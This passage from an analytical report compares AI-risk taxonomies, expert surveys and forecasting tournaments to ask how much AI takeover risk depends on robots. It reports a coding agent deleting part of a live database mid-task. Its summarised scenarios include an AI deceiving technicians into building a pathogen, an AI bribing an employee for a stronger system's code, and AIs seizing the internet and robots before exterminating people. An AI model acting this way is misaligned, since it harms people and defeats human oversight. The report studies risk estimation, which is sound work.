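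Chin took that chain from a fictional scenario, and he acknowledges that people who warn of sudden loss of control typically don't spell out its physical steps. They argue that catastrophe is the default once a misaligned superintelligence exists, so they concentrate on preventing one. The critics have a fair point here, because the argument is least specific about the steps for which an AI might need a body. But Chin doesn't think the category depends on robots. He compares it to the 1973 military coup in Chile and finds it conceivable that an AI could one day orchestrate something similar remotely.

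*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) has the narrowest scheme, covering only events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts these events into five categories by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, who: unintentional killing, and intentional killing by states, by institutions, by individuals or by AI. An event that fits more than one category goes into the earliest that fits.

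| Scheme | What divides the categories | Where a robot takeover belongs | Where robots appear | Which categories need no AI-controlled body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues: 24 subdomains | Type of hazard or harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Autonomous weapons, under misuse | All 24 |
| Bengio and colleagues: 8 risks | Malice, malfunction or widespread use | Loss of control, under malfunctions | Robotics, as a type of AI | All 8 |
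| Hendrycks and colleagues: 4 sources | What goes wrong | Rogue AIs | Autonomous weapons, under the AI race | All 4 |
| Kasirzadeh: 2 types | One event or a slow build-up | Decisive risk | In neither category's definition | Both |
| Chin: 6 risks | Chain of causes | Sudden loss of control | Drones, under sudden loss of control; autonomous weapons, beside cyberattacks | All 6, though the modelled takeover uses drones |
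| Critch and Tsimerman: 5 categories | Who, if anyone, intends to kill | Intentional killing by AI | Four of the five example stories | All 5 by definition, though only one story has no robots |

The last column follows from how the categories are defined, because every category covers events that could happen without an AI controlling a body. A critic who accepts the physical-reach version therefore can't remove a whole category from any of the six schemes. At most, the critic can remove part of one, and the schemes include no estimate of how large that part is.

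### Robots outside the takeover category

Most of these taxonomies classify autonomous weapons separately from takeover. Slattery and colleagues put them under misuse, in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. They acknowledge that such weapons could malfunction or escape control, but in most cases they attribute the risk to the people who decide to use them. However, if an AI hacked into military hardware and seized the weapons, they would classify that under a different subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". A robot uprising could therefore fall under three of the 24 subdomains.

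One of the 74 frameworks in the repository is about embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. Slattery and colleagues matched its risks to nine subdomains, including privacy, weapons, overreliance on AI and job quality. They matched none to the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, so this framework, at least, was about robot safety risks other than takeover.

Critch and Tsimerman's stories show the same separation. In their unintentional case, robots gain legal rights, take over almost all work and become most of the electorate. Solar panels replace farmland and people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. In the case about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate when an enemy crosses a line, and the retaliation escalates into a world war. These killings count as human acts because people wrote the drones' rules.

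Only the story about intentional killing by AI involves a takeover in the usual sense, and even there robots have a limited role at first. A social media AI asks a robotics company for machines to entertain its viewers. It later uses one to deliver a bag of cash to an employee of another AI company, who hands over the code for a more capable system. The two AIs seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and a sizeable minority of humanity sides with them in the war that follows. The survivors live comfortably under AI rule. The AIs exterminate them only after secretly building enough robots to run an economy without people.

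That order of events fits the dependence argument. Critch and Tsimerman offer this one invented story as a possibility, not a forecast, so we can't infer from it how likely such a sequence is. But it shows that a single category can include both a takeover that relied heavily on human helpers and an extinction that relied on robots.

### One pathogen, several categories

The taxonomies disagree most visibly about cases in which an AI acts through people. Suppose laboratory workers build a deadly pathogen with an AI's help and somebody releases it. A terrorist group might be using the AI as an adviser, or the AI itself might be trying to kill people and have tricked honest technicians into thinking they are making a vaccine. People do the same physical work in both cases, and no robot is involved.

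Slattery and colleagues would put the terrorists under misuse and the deceptive AI under AI pursuing its own goals. The AI's ability to design the pathogen or deceive the technicians would also fit their subdomain for dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. Their coders had to pick the single most relevant subdomain for each entry, and the choice usually follows who caused the harm. The sources attribute 76% of the entries under weapons and mass harm to humans, and 74% of those under AI pursuing its own goals to AI. But they also attribute 14% of the weapons entries to AI. A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

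Bengio and colleagues class the terrorists under malicious use and the deceptive AI under malfunctions. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly separate malicious use from rogue AIs. In Chin's chain for biological weapons, a malicious person uses a design tool to design the agent, then produces and releases it, causing mass casualties. The same attack counts as a sudden loss of control if a superintelligent AI plans it. Kasirzadeh's scheme depends less on motive than on the state of the world. The pathogen would be a decisive risk if it caused the catastrophe by itself, but it could be the last step of an accumulative one if earlier disruptions had already weakened hospitals and governments.

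Critch and Tsimerman's rule assigns a case to the earliest category that fits. If the AI deceived the technicians, only the AI intended to kill, and the case belongs to killing by AI. But if the AI persuaded a few willing people to join in, the case would, oddly, go under killing by individuals, which comes earlier in the list, even if the whole plan was the AI's. Their own pathogen story falls under institutions. In it, a robotics company at war with governments uses its robots to set up a laboratory, then sends out drones carrying the disease, hoping to bargain with a vaccine it keeps for itself.

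These differences matter when estimating how much risk would remain if AI had no body. A forecaster might put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4%, with a quarter of that coming through robots, a quarter through pathogens made by deceived people, and half through money, hacking and political influence. If she accepts the physical-reach version and removes the whole category, she subtracts all four percentage points. Only one of those points depended on robots, so she would also have removed three points of risk that did not, including the risk from pathogens.

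Some of the risk from institutions would disappear in a world without capable robots, because Critch and Tsimerman's robotics company needs machines both to make its pathogen and to spread it. A forecaster who left that risk unchanged because no AI takes over would overestimate the risk that remains.

### Why counting categories gives no probabilities

Each of the six schemes has one main category for a robot takeover. If every category in a scheme had equal weight, that category would account for about 4% of the risk in the MIT repository, 13% in the International AI Safety Report, 17% in Chin's scheme, 20% in Critch and Tsimerman's, 25% in Hendrycks and colleagues' and 50% in Kasirzadeh's. These percentages differ only because the schemes divide the other risks into different numbers of categories.

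The number of entries in each of the repository's categories is no better a guide to catastrophic risk. About 7% of its risks concern AI pursuing its own goals, and 5% concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8%, but that doesn't make it more likely to end civilisation. The percentages reflect how often frameworks list a risk and how many separate items they divide it into.

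The way Slattery and colleagues built the database also affects the counts. They included only frameworks that cover several categories of risk, which would exclude even a long study of a single danger, such as Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. They developed the 24 subdomains from a taxonomy of harms from language models, which had no category for an AI with its own aims. When too many risks did not fit, they added a domain for the safety and failures of AI systems. They say the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

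Most of the 24 subdomains probably account for very little of the risk of human extinction. It is hard to see how unequal performance across groups or the devaluation of creative work could cause extinction without first leading to a harm in another category. A forecaster who put the chance of extinction at 3% might assign two of those three percentage points to AI pursuing its own goals. Another might assign it a tenth of a point and nearly all the rest to weapons. Both could use the same 24 subdomains without contradicting anything in the repository.

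A taxonomy is more useful for finding what an argument has left out. A critic who has shown that robots are far from ready can go through the 24 subdomains and see that weapons, competition between states and the concentration of power remain. By the repository's own description, its subdomains overlap, so a forecaster who gave each one a probability and added them up would count some events twice. Critch and Tsimerman's ordering rule avoids this problem, so the probabilities of their five categories could be added. However, the total would cover only the killing of nearly everyone and would exclude a takeover that left people alive but powerless.

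Estimating how much risk the embodiment objection removes takes two numbers for each pathway. The *conditional share* is the probability that the pathway was the cause, given that an AI catastrophe has happened. The *dependence fraction* is the part of the pathway's probability that would vanish if a given version of the objection were true. In the example of the 4% loss of control, the dependence fraction for the physical-reach version was a quarter. Both numbers are judgements about likelihood, so they have to come from people rather than a taxonomy. The 272 experts who rated all 24 subdomains for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* supplied them in part.

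## How do expert surveys divide the risk among pathways?

A 2020 survey is still the most direct measurement of the conditional shares. Respondents to later surveys judged how likely each risk was on its own, how much concern it deserved, or where more effort should go. Those answers are harder to turn into shares, but two of the later surveys included far more experts.

### Supposing that the catastrophe has happened

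The organisers of the 2020 survey wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each person to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. They chose the five that had been most prominent in earlier debate:

- *Superintelligence.* A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's book.
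- *Influence-seeking AIs.* Many AI systems acquire a drive for influence during training, and they or their successors eventually take control of the future from people.
- *Easy-to-measure goals.* AI systems pursue targets that people can measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- *War.* Developments in AI bring about or worsen a war between humans, which ends in an existential catastrophe.
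- *Misuse.* One or more people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The five scenarios were nearly tied, with medians between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for each scenario and 25% for "other", because a minority of respondents put most of their probability on one option.

The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them 50% combined. That figure includes the easy-to-measure goals scenario, in which nobody seizes power, so it isn't the share for AI takeover by force. Paul Christiano set out this scenario, along with the influence-seeking one, in a 2019 essay. For example, a police force might tell its AI to reduce reported crime, and a company might tell its AI to raise profits. Both systems get better at meeting their targets, while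 the people in charge get worse at noticing that the targets no longer track public safety or customers' interests. With enough such systems running at once, people could lose the ability to steer their society even though no AI tried to take control.

The physical-reach and motivation versions of the embodiment objection do little to weaken that scenario, because it requires no robots and people supply the goals. Without it, the two scenarios in which AIs take control account for about a third of the probability, based on the mean estimates. Some of the 25% for "other" might belong with them, but most of the scenarios that respondents described under that heading had no public write-up. That one-third share includes takeover by any method, since the descriptions of those two scenarios don't specify how AIs take control.

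The scenarios had similar median probabilities, but respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario and 51% did so for at least two. The middle half of the answers typically spanned 15 to 31 percentage points. On average, answers lay 9 to 18 points from the centre, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The similar medians are therefore poor evidence that the pathways are equally likely.

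The definition of catastrophe was also very broad. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The organisers confirmed that they meant to include such cases, but they could not tell whether respondents had understood this. Because the broad definition includes more catastrophes without a takeover, it lowers takeover's share of the total risk. A critic who counts only catastrophes that AI itself brings about would therefore need to assign takeover a larger share than respondents did.

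Since they started working on AI safety or governance, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. The organisers noted that these respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less plausible, since they might have come to think that something else would happen first.

### Twenty-four risks over five years

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times, anonymously, and sees the group's answers and reasons before each new round. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number of experts per risk ranged from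 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for AI pursuing its own goals.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

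The bar for a catastrophe was low. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state, or a power cut across several countries would each meet it. Experts were instructed to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, according to the guidance MIT FutureTech published with the results, so a purely financial disaster counted in full. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial bar from $10 billion after experts who tested the questions pointed out that some existing harms already cost more than that each year.

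These are the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

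The order of these five risks means little. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, and these five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, with heavily overlapping intervals.

AI pursuing its own goals, the subdomain that includes takeover, is not among the top five by average severity. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe by eight points to 9%, which puts the business-as-usual figure at about 17%, give or take a point for rounding. That is roughly level with competitive dynamics and higher than false information. It ranks lower on average severity because that measure also counts lesser harms, and experts evidently thought AI pursuing its own goals was more likely than false information to do either great damage or little.

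Dividing takeover's 17% by the sum of the 24 percentages doesn't give its share of the risk, because that sum is more than 210%. Eighteen of the percentages are above 10% and the other six are above 5%.

The percentages can't be added because the subdomains overlap. Part of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is also included in the 17% for misalignment and the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics overlaps in another way, since a race between companies causes harm mainly by making some other disaster more likely. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers say that nobody should combine the figures into one.

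If all 24 catastrophes were in effect the same event, the chance of it would be about 21.5%, the figure for the likeliest. If they were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be about 89% or more. The panel never estimated how much they overlap, so its answers are compatible with any total between the two. Without a total, we can't calculate each pathway's share of the risk.

The experts' written reasons help show what they had in mind when they rated misalignment. Some rejected the idea of an AI with goals, and one wrote that harm would come from human values that people had put into the model. Another instead cited a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while carrying out a task. In this expert's view, the deletion was a goal of the AI's, however it arose, and it conflicted with what people wanted. Critics of the motivation version make a similar reply, that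 a goal supplied by someone else is enough.

Others described very different disasters. One expected many narrow systems, each maximising something like profit or managing a power grid, to cause a growing number of smaller economic and social harms before 2030. Another worried about misaligned agents carrying out long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The expert who described the coding agent also imagined an AI that controls laboratory experiments and creates a virus that escapes. The AIs in the power grid and the laboratory do control physical equipment, but they aren't trying to take over. The 17% therefore covers misalignment of every kind, and misaligned takeover could be a small part of it.

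The panel had weaknesses that probably pushed its estimates up. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts were AI risk specialists with no forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each person rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Their estimates are also far above those from forecasting tournaments, which used a much higher threshold. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), power centralisation (24%) and disinformation (22%). Misalignment again ranked outside the top five.

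### What worries AI researchers in general

Specialists in AI risk have already decided that the subject is worth their time, so a survey of AI researchers more generally gives a broader view. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

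| Scenario | Share giving it "substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two other scenarios involve misaligned AI. In one, a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by extreme concern, these came seventh and tenth. More than 30% of respondents still thought each deserved at least substantial concern.

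Concern mixes likelihood with severity, so the ranking doesn't establish that AI researchers think misuse matters far more than takeover. A researcher might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are certain to spread, and less concerned about a hostile superintelligence because it is unlikely, while still believing that the superintelligence accounts for most of the extinction risk. Grace and colleagues say that their results cannot separate likelihood from severity. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which harms researchers expect to experience than of what would cause a catastrophe.

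A separate question bears more directly on the motivation version. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, the trait on which the takeover argument most depends, was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance. Researchers disagreed about this trait, as they did about the others, and a trait can be dangerous even if it is less likely than not to appear.

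The survey did include two questions that seem to give the share of AI catastrophes that come from loss of control, but the median answers imply an impossible share. One random group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. A second random group gave the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Dividing the second median by the first gives a share of 200%.

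Extinction from one particular AI cause can't be likelier than extinction from all AI causes together, but the two groups contained different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. The likeliest explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. If a few words can double a median, small differences between the scenarios in any of these surveys deserve little weight.

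The survey is stronger on who took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, its lead researcher explains that the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, 15% of whom replied, and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people already worried about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

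Its main weakness now is its age. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved thirteen years earlier. Their opinions about what is dangerous may have changed as fast. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and described its results as coming soon.

### What worries the leaders of AI safety

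The most recent of these surveys, in February 2026, went to a much narrower group. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all answers fell between 5% and 95%.

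These numbers cover more than AI takeover. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility that might not make the future bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to successors who shared many human values.

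The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources into each area, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They did not ask how the risk divides among causes. The clearest answer concerned AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on this, and the average was +0.78. For takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14.

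That doesn't show that these leaders think a human dictator is likelier than an AI one. People can want to move money away from the largest risk if it already gets most of the funding, and one respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed neglected. The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected advanced AI later, while those who gave even odds to its arrival by 2032 leaned towards more of it.

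The results started an argument about who had been invited. One researcher commented that the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a cluster of views associated with the effective altruism movement and a few of its offices. Prominent members of the cluster had then written widely read memos urging more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put those memos on the reading list. In his opinion, reporting the poll as the view of the field's leaders mostly amplified views that were already prominent. He guessed that the cluster made up about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

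One of the organisers agreed that the attendees leaned towards that cluster and that some of the talks and most popular memos had stressed human takeover, but he thought the critic overstated the effect. After an early selection, the organisers had ranked memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading any, though he didn't have full data. A different commenter listed groups whose leading thinkers might be missing, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

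The critics are right about the limits of the sample, which matter more for how the risk is divided among pathways than for its total size. People who spend their careers on existential risk were already known to think it is high. The surprising result was the preference for work on human takeover, which a reading list could most easily have produced. That preference is reasonable evidence that influential people now take the pathway seriously, but it can't be used to estimate the pathway's share of the risk.

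### Why experts disagree

The answers depend heavily on who is answering, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines what separates the groups. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. About two-thirds of the experts were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. Several of the statements are close to parts of the embodiment objection.

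| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

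The last three columns are average answers on a scale from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement.

More than a third of the experts accept the conclusion of the motivation version, that AI will have no goals of its own. A similar proportion accept that people could always switch AI off, which the physical-reach version requires. Field found that people who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger, while people who saw it as an agent tended to expect a drive for self-preservation and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

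Safety researchers and academics differed by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation would emerge, but by more than a point and a half on whether people could turn a bad AI off. These results suggest that the most worried experts disagree with their colleagues mainly about how much control people would keep, and much less about what goals an AI would have. The safety group contained only about ten people, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the gap on turning off a bad AI is hard to attribute to chance.

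Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among people familiar with it, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. This modest difference has at least two explanations. Learning the argument may change people's minds, or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to look for it. Field also gave participants short readings about AI safety, and their opinions barely changed, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

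Some experts raised the division among pathways unprompted in their written comments. One thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI, when the danger lay in slow structural harms such as inequality, fake news and military confrontation. Another worried about unethical corporations. Both would probably accept much of the embodiment objection and still give a high figure for AI risk.

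### No survey asked about robots

None of these surveys included a question about whether an AI takeover would depend on robots or other machines the AI controlled. Physical machines appear in them, but never as a condition for takeover. In the Delphi study, one expert cited drones in the war in Ukraine as evidence that dangerous AI capabilities were already causing severe harm, though people are fighting that war. In Grace and colleagues' survey, developing and using powerful weapons is one example of what an AI with badly set goals might do, but the wording doesn't specify whether it would need people to build or deliver them.

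Robots had their largest role in the February 2026 survey, where they affected respondents' dates for artificial general intelligence. The organisers defined it as AI that could take over more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs. Several respondents said this definition made their estimates later. One expected robots to be the limiting factor and would have given dates one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer. People with this view think AI will be able to do nearly all office work some time before it can do without human hands, and the physical-reach version is strongest during that period. The organisers did not ask them whether the risk of takeover would be lower in those years.

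Field's list of statements is some evidence that experts give little weight to AI's lack of a body as a reason for safety. Field drew the list from 42 interviews with AI researchers, keeping the nine main objections they had raised. The interviewees had many doubts about goals, timing and off switches, but the list includes no statement about bodies or robots. The interviews date from 2022, and an objection can be sound without being popular. Still, if researchers had commonly thought that AI was safe because it had no body, that objection should have appeared on the list.

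To fill the gap, a survey would need a follow-up to the 2020 question on how much of each scenario's probability would remain if AI systems could never direct machines of their own. Suppose two people each gave 30% to the scenarios in which AIs take control, and so answered the 2020 question identically. On the follow-up, the one who pictures captured drones and automated factories would lower that to 5%, while the one who pictures blackmail, money and loyal officials would lower it only to 28%.

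Wording would still be a problem. Mentioning loss of control seems to have raised Grace and colleagues' median from 5% to 10%, and mentioning robots could have a similar effect by bringing drone armies to mind. The safest design would split a panel at random and ask one half how much of the risk would remain without robots and the other half how much would disappear. If the two answers did not add up to the whole, the difference would show how much the wording affected the result.

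## What do forecasters' estimates say about where the risk comes from?

Forecasting tournaments provide a probability for a precisely defined catastrophe and the forecasters' written reasons for it, both of which most expert surveys lack. The reasons matter here because a forecaster who gives a low probability may already have lowered it to account for AI's lack of a physical body.

### The 2022 tournament

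The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. They made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them. Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was right, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

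| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 are roughly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction, but the two groups agree fairly well on extinction's share of catastrophe risk, which is about a fifth for superforecasters and a quarter for experts. These shares are rough because they are ratios of medians. Both groups therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Since extinction is the outcome that depends most on robots, this limits how much the physical-reach version of the objection can lower the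 catastrophe estimates.

The organisers asked whether AI "will cause human extinction" or cut the population below 5,000. The question didn't specify how this would happen, and the teams interpreted it broadly in their written summaries. One team worried that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning, fail to understand it, and end up in a nuclear war by mistake. It also thought an AI that gained strong control over logistics could do great harm, citing the supply chain chaos during the Covid pandemic. Many members of a second team cited a pathogen that an AI developed or released, on purpose or by accident. A third team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of launching a nuclear attack and then decides to prove itself in a real one.

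The 2.13% and 12% estimates therefore each cover several pathways, including some in which people control the weapons and AI only gives bad advice. The organisers didn't ask anyone to divide the estimates by pathway.

The same summaries contain several forms of the physical-reach argument. One team expected the world's armed forces to try to destroy chip supplies, mining and robot manufacturing while a hostile AI was trying to control them. Another doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could build and spread a pathogen capable of killing a tenth of humanity without "the cooperation of the targets of its attack". The most common doubt about extinction concerned scale. Two million people live in the Sahara, and several teams saw no reason for an AI to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

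A follow-up survey gives some idea of how much such doubts lowered the estimates. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. Full substitution would seem to include mining, driving and soldiering, so the question comes close to assuming that AI can act physically. Under this condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

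If the superforecasters' estimates were low mainly because AI lacks physical abilities, supposing that it had them should have raised the estimates much more. Their 1% estimate for a world with fully capable machines must rest mostly on other doubts, such as whether AI would want to kill people, whether people would stop it, and whether the last survivors could be reached. The increase also overstates the effect of physical abilities, because the same supposition makes AI more intelligent. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, which raises the second estimate slightly for reasons unrelated to AI.

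Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved superforecasters and experts towards each other's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That gives no reason to prefer either estimate, 2.13% or 12%, over the other, and accuracy over three years is weak evidence about accuracy over eighty.

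Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle the matter either. The best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates than their colleagues, with medians for catastrophe by 2100 of 1.82% among the top superforecasters and 3% among the top experts, but there were only five top experts. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better mainly by predicting one another, which may be because they belong to a small community and have often discussed such questions together.

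### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030, using the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

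If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. So even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in 2026 was slightly less worried than the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament. They were different people, and the tournament's experts included specialists in existential risk, so this is not good evidence that experts have become less worried.

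The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the other, which is right for 2050 and 2100. (By 2030 it is more than ten times higher, though from a tiny base.) This increase can't be divided between smarter AI and capable robots, because the rapid scenario assumes both. A forecaster who thinks robots account for the whole increase and one who thinks they account for none of it could both answer 2% and 10%. Separating their views would take a third scenario, in which AI matches the best humans at cognitive work but remains poor at physical tasks.

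The 2% is also not an estimate of the risk without robots. The slow scenario describes 2030, but the forecast runs to 2100, so some of the 2% may come from robots that panel members expect in the 2060s.

The reasons panel members gave were more about the speed of AI progress than about AI having physical bodies. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

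Forecasters also disagreed about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, an ordinary-looking pandemic or nuclear war in the 2080s would count as an AI catastrophe. The more such disasters a forecaster attributes to AI, the smaller the share of AI risk that can depend on AI having a body, because people could cause these disasters themselves.

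#### Smaller disasters

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. If it does happen, experts and superforecasters think there is a 50% chance that it will come by 2035.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation by people. Saeri and colleagues' panel also ranked cyberattacks high, but rated them in the same category as weapons.

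Two of those five causes, military systems and transport accidents, can involve machines that an AI directs, but neither is a takeover. An AI driving a lorry could kill people by hitting a crowd, but that wouldn't add to the risk of losing control of the world. The other three causes don't require an AI-controlled machine.

The ranking is weak evidence about larger catastrophes. One airliner crash would pass the threshold of 50 deaths, so frequent, limited accidents dominate the answers. Deliberate weaponisation is probably low on the list because it is rare, but a single engineered pathogen could kill more people than every transport accident in history, and forecasters have made separate estimates for biological weapons. Power grid errors might rank first among causes of events that kill hundreds but cause very few events that kill 800 million. The estimates are 62% for the small event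 and 2% to 10% for the catastrophe, which implies that experts expect most AI disasters to fall far short of the higher threshold.

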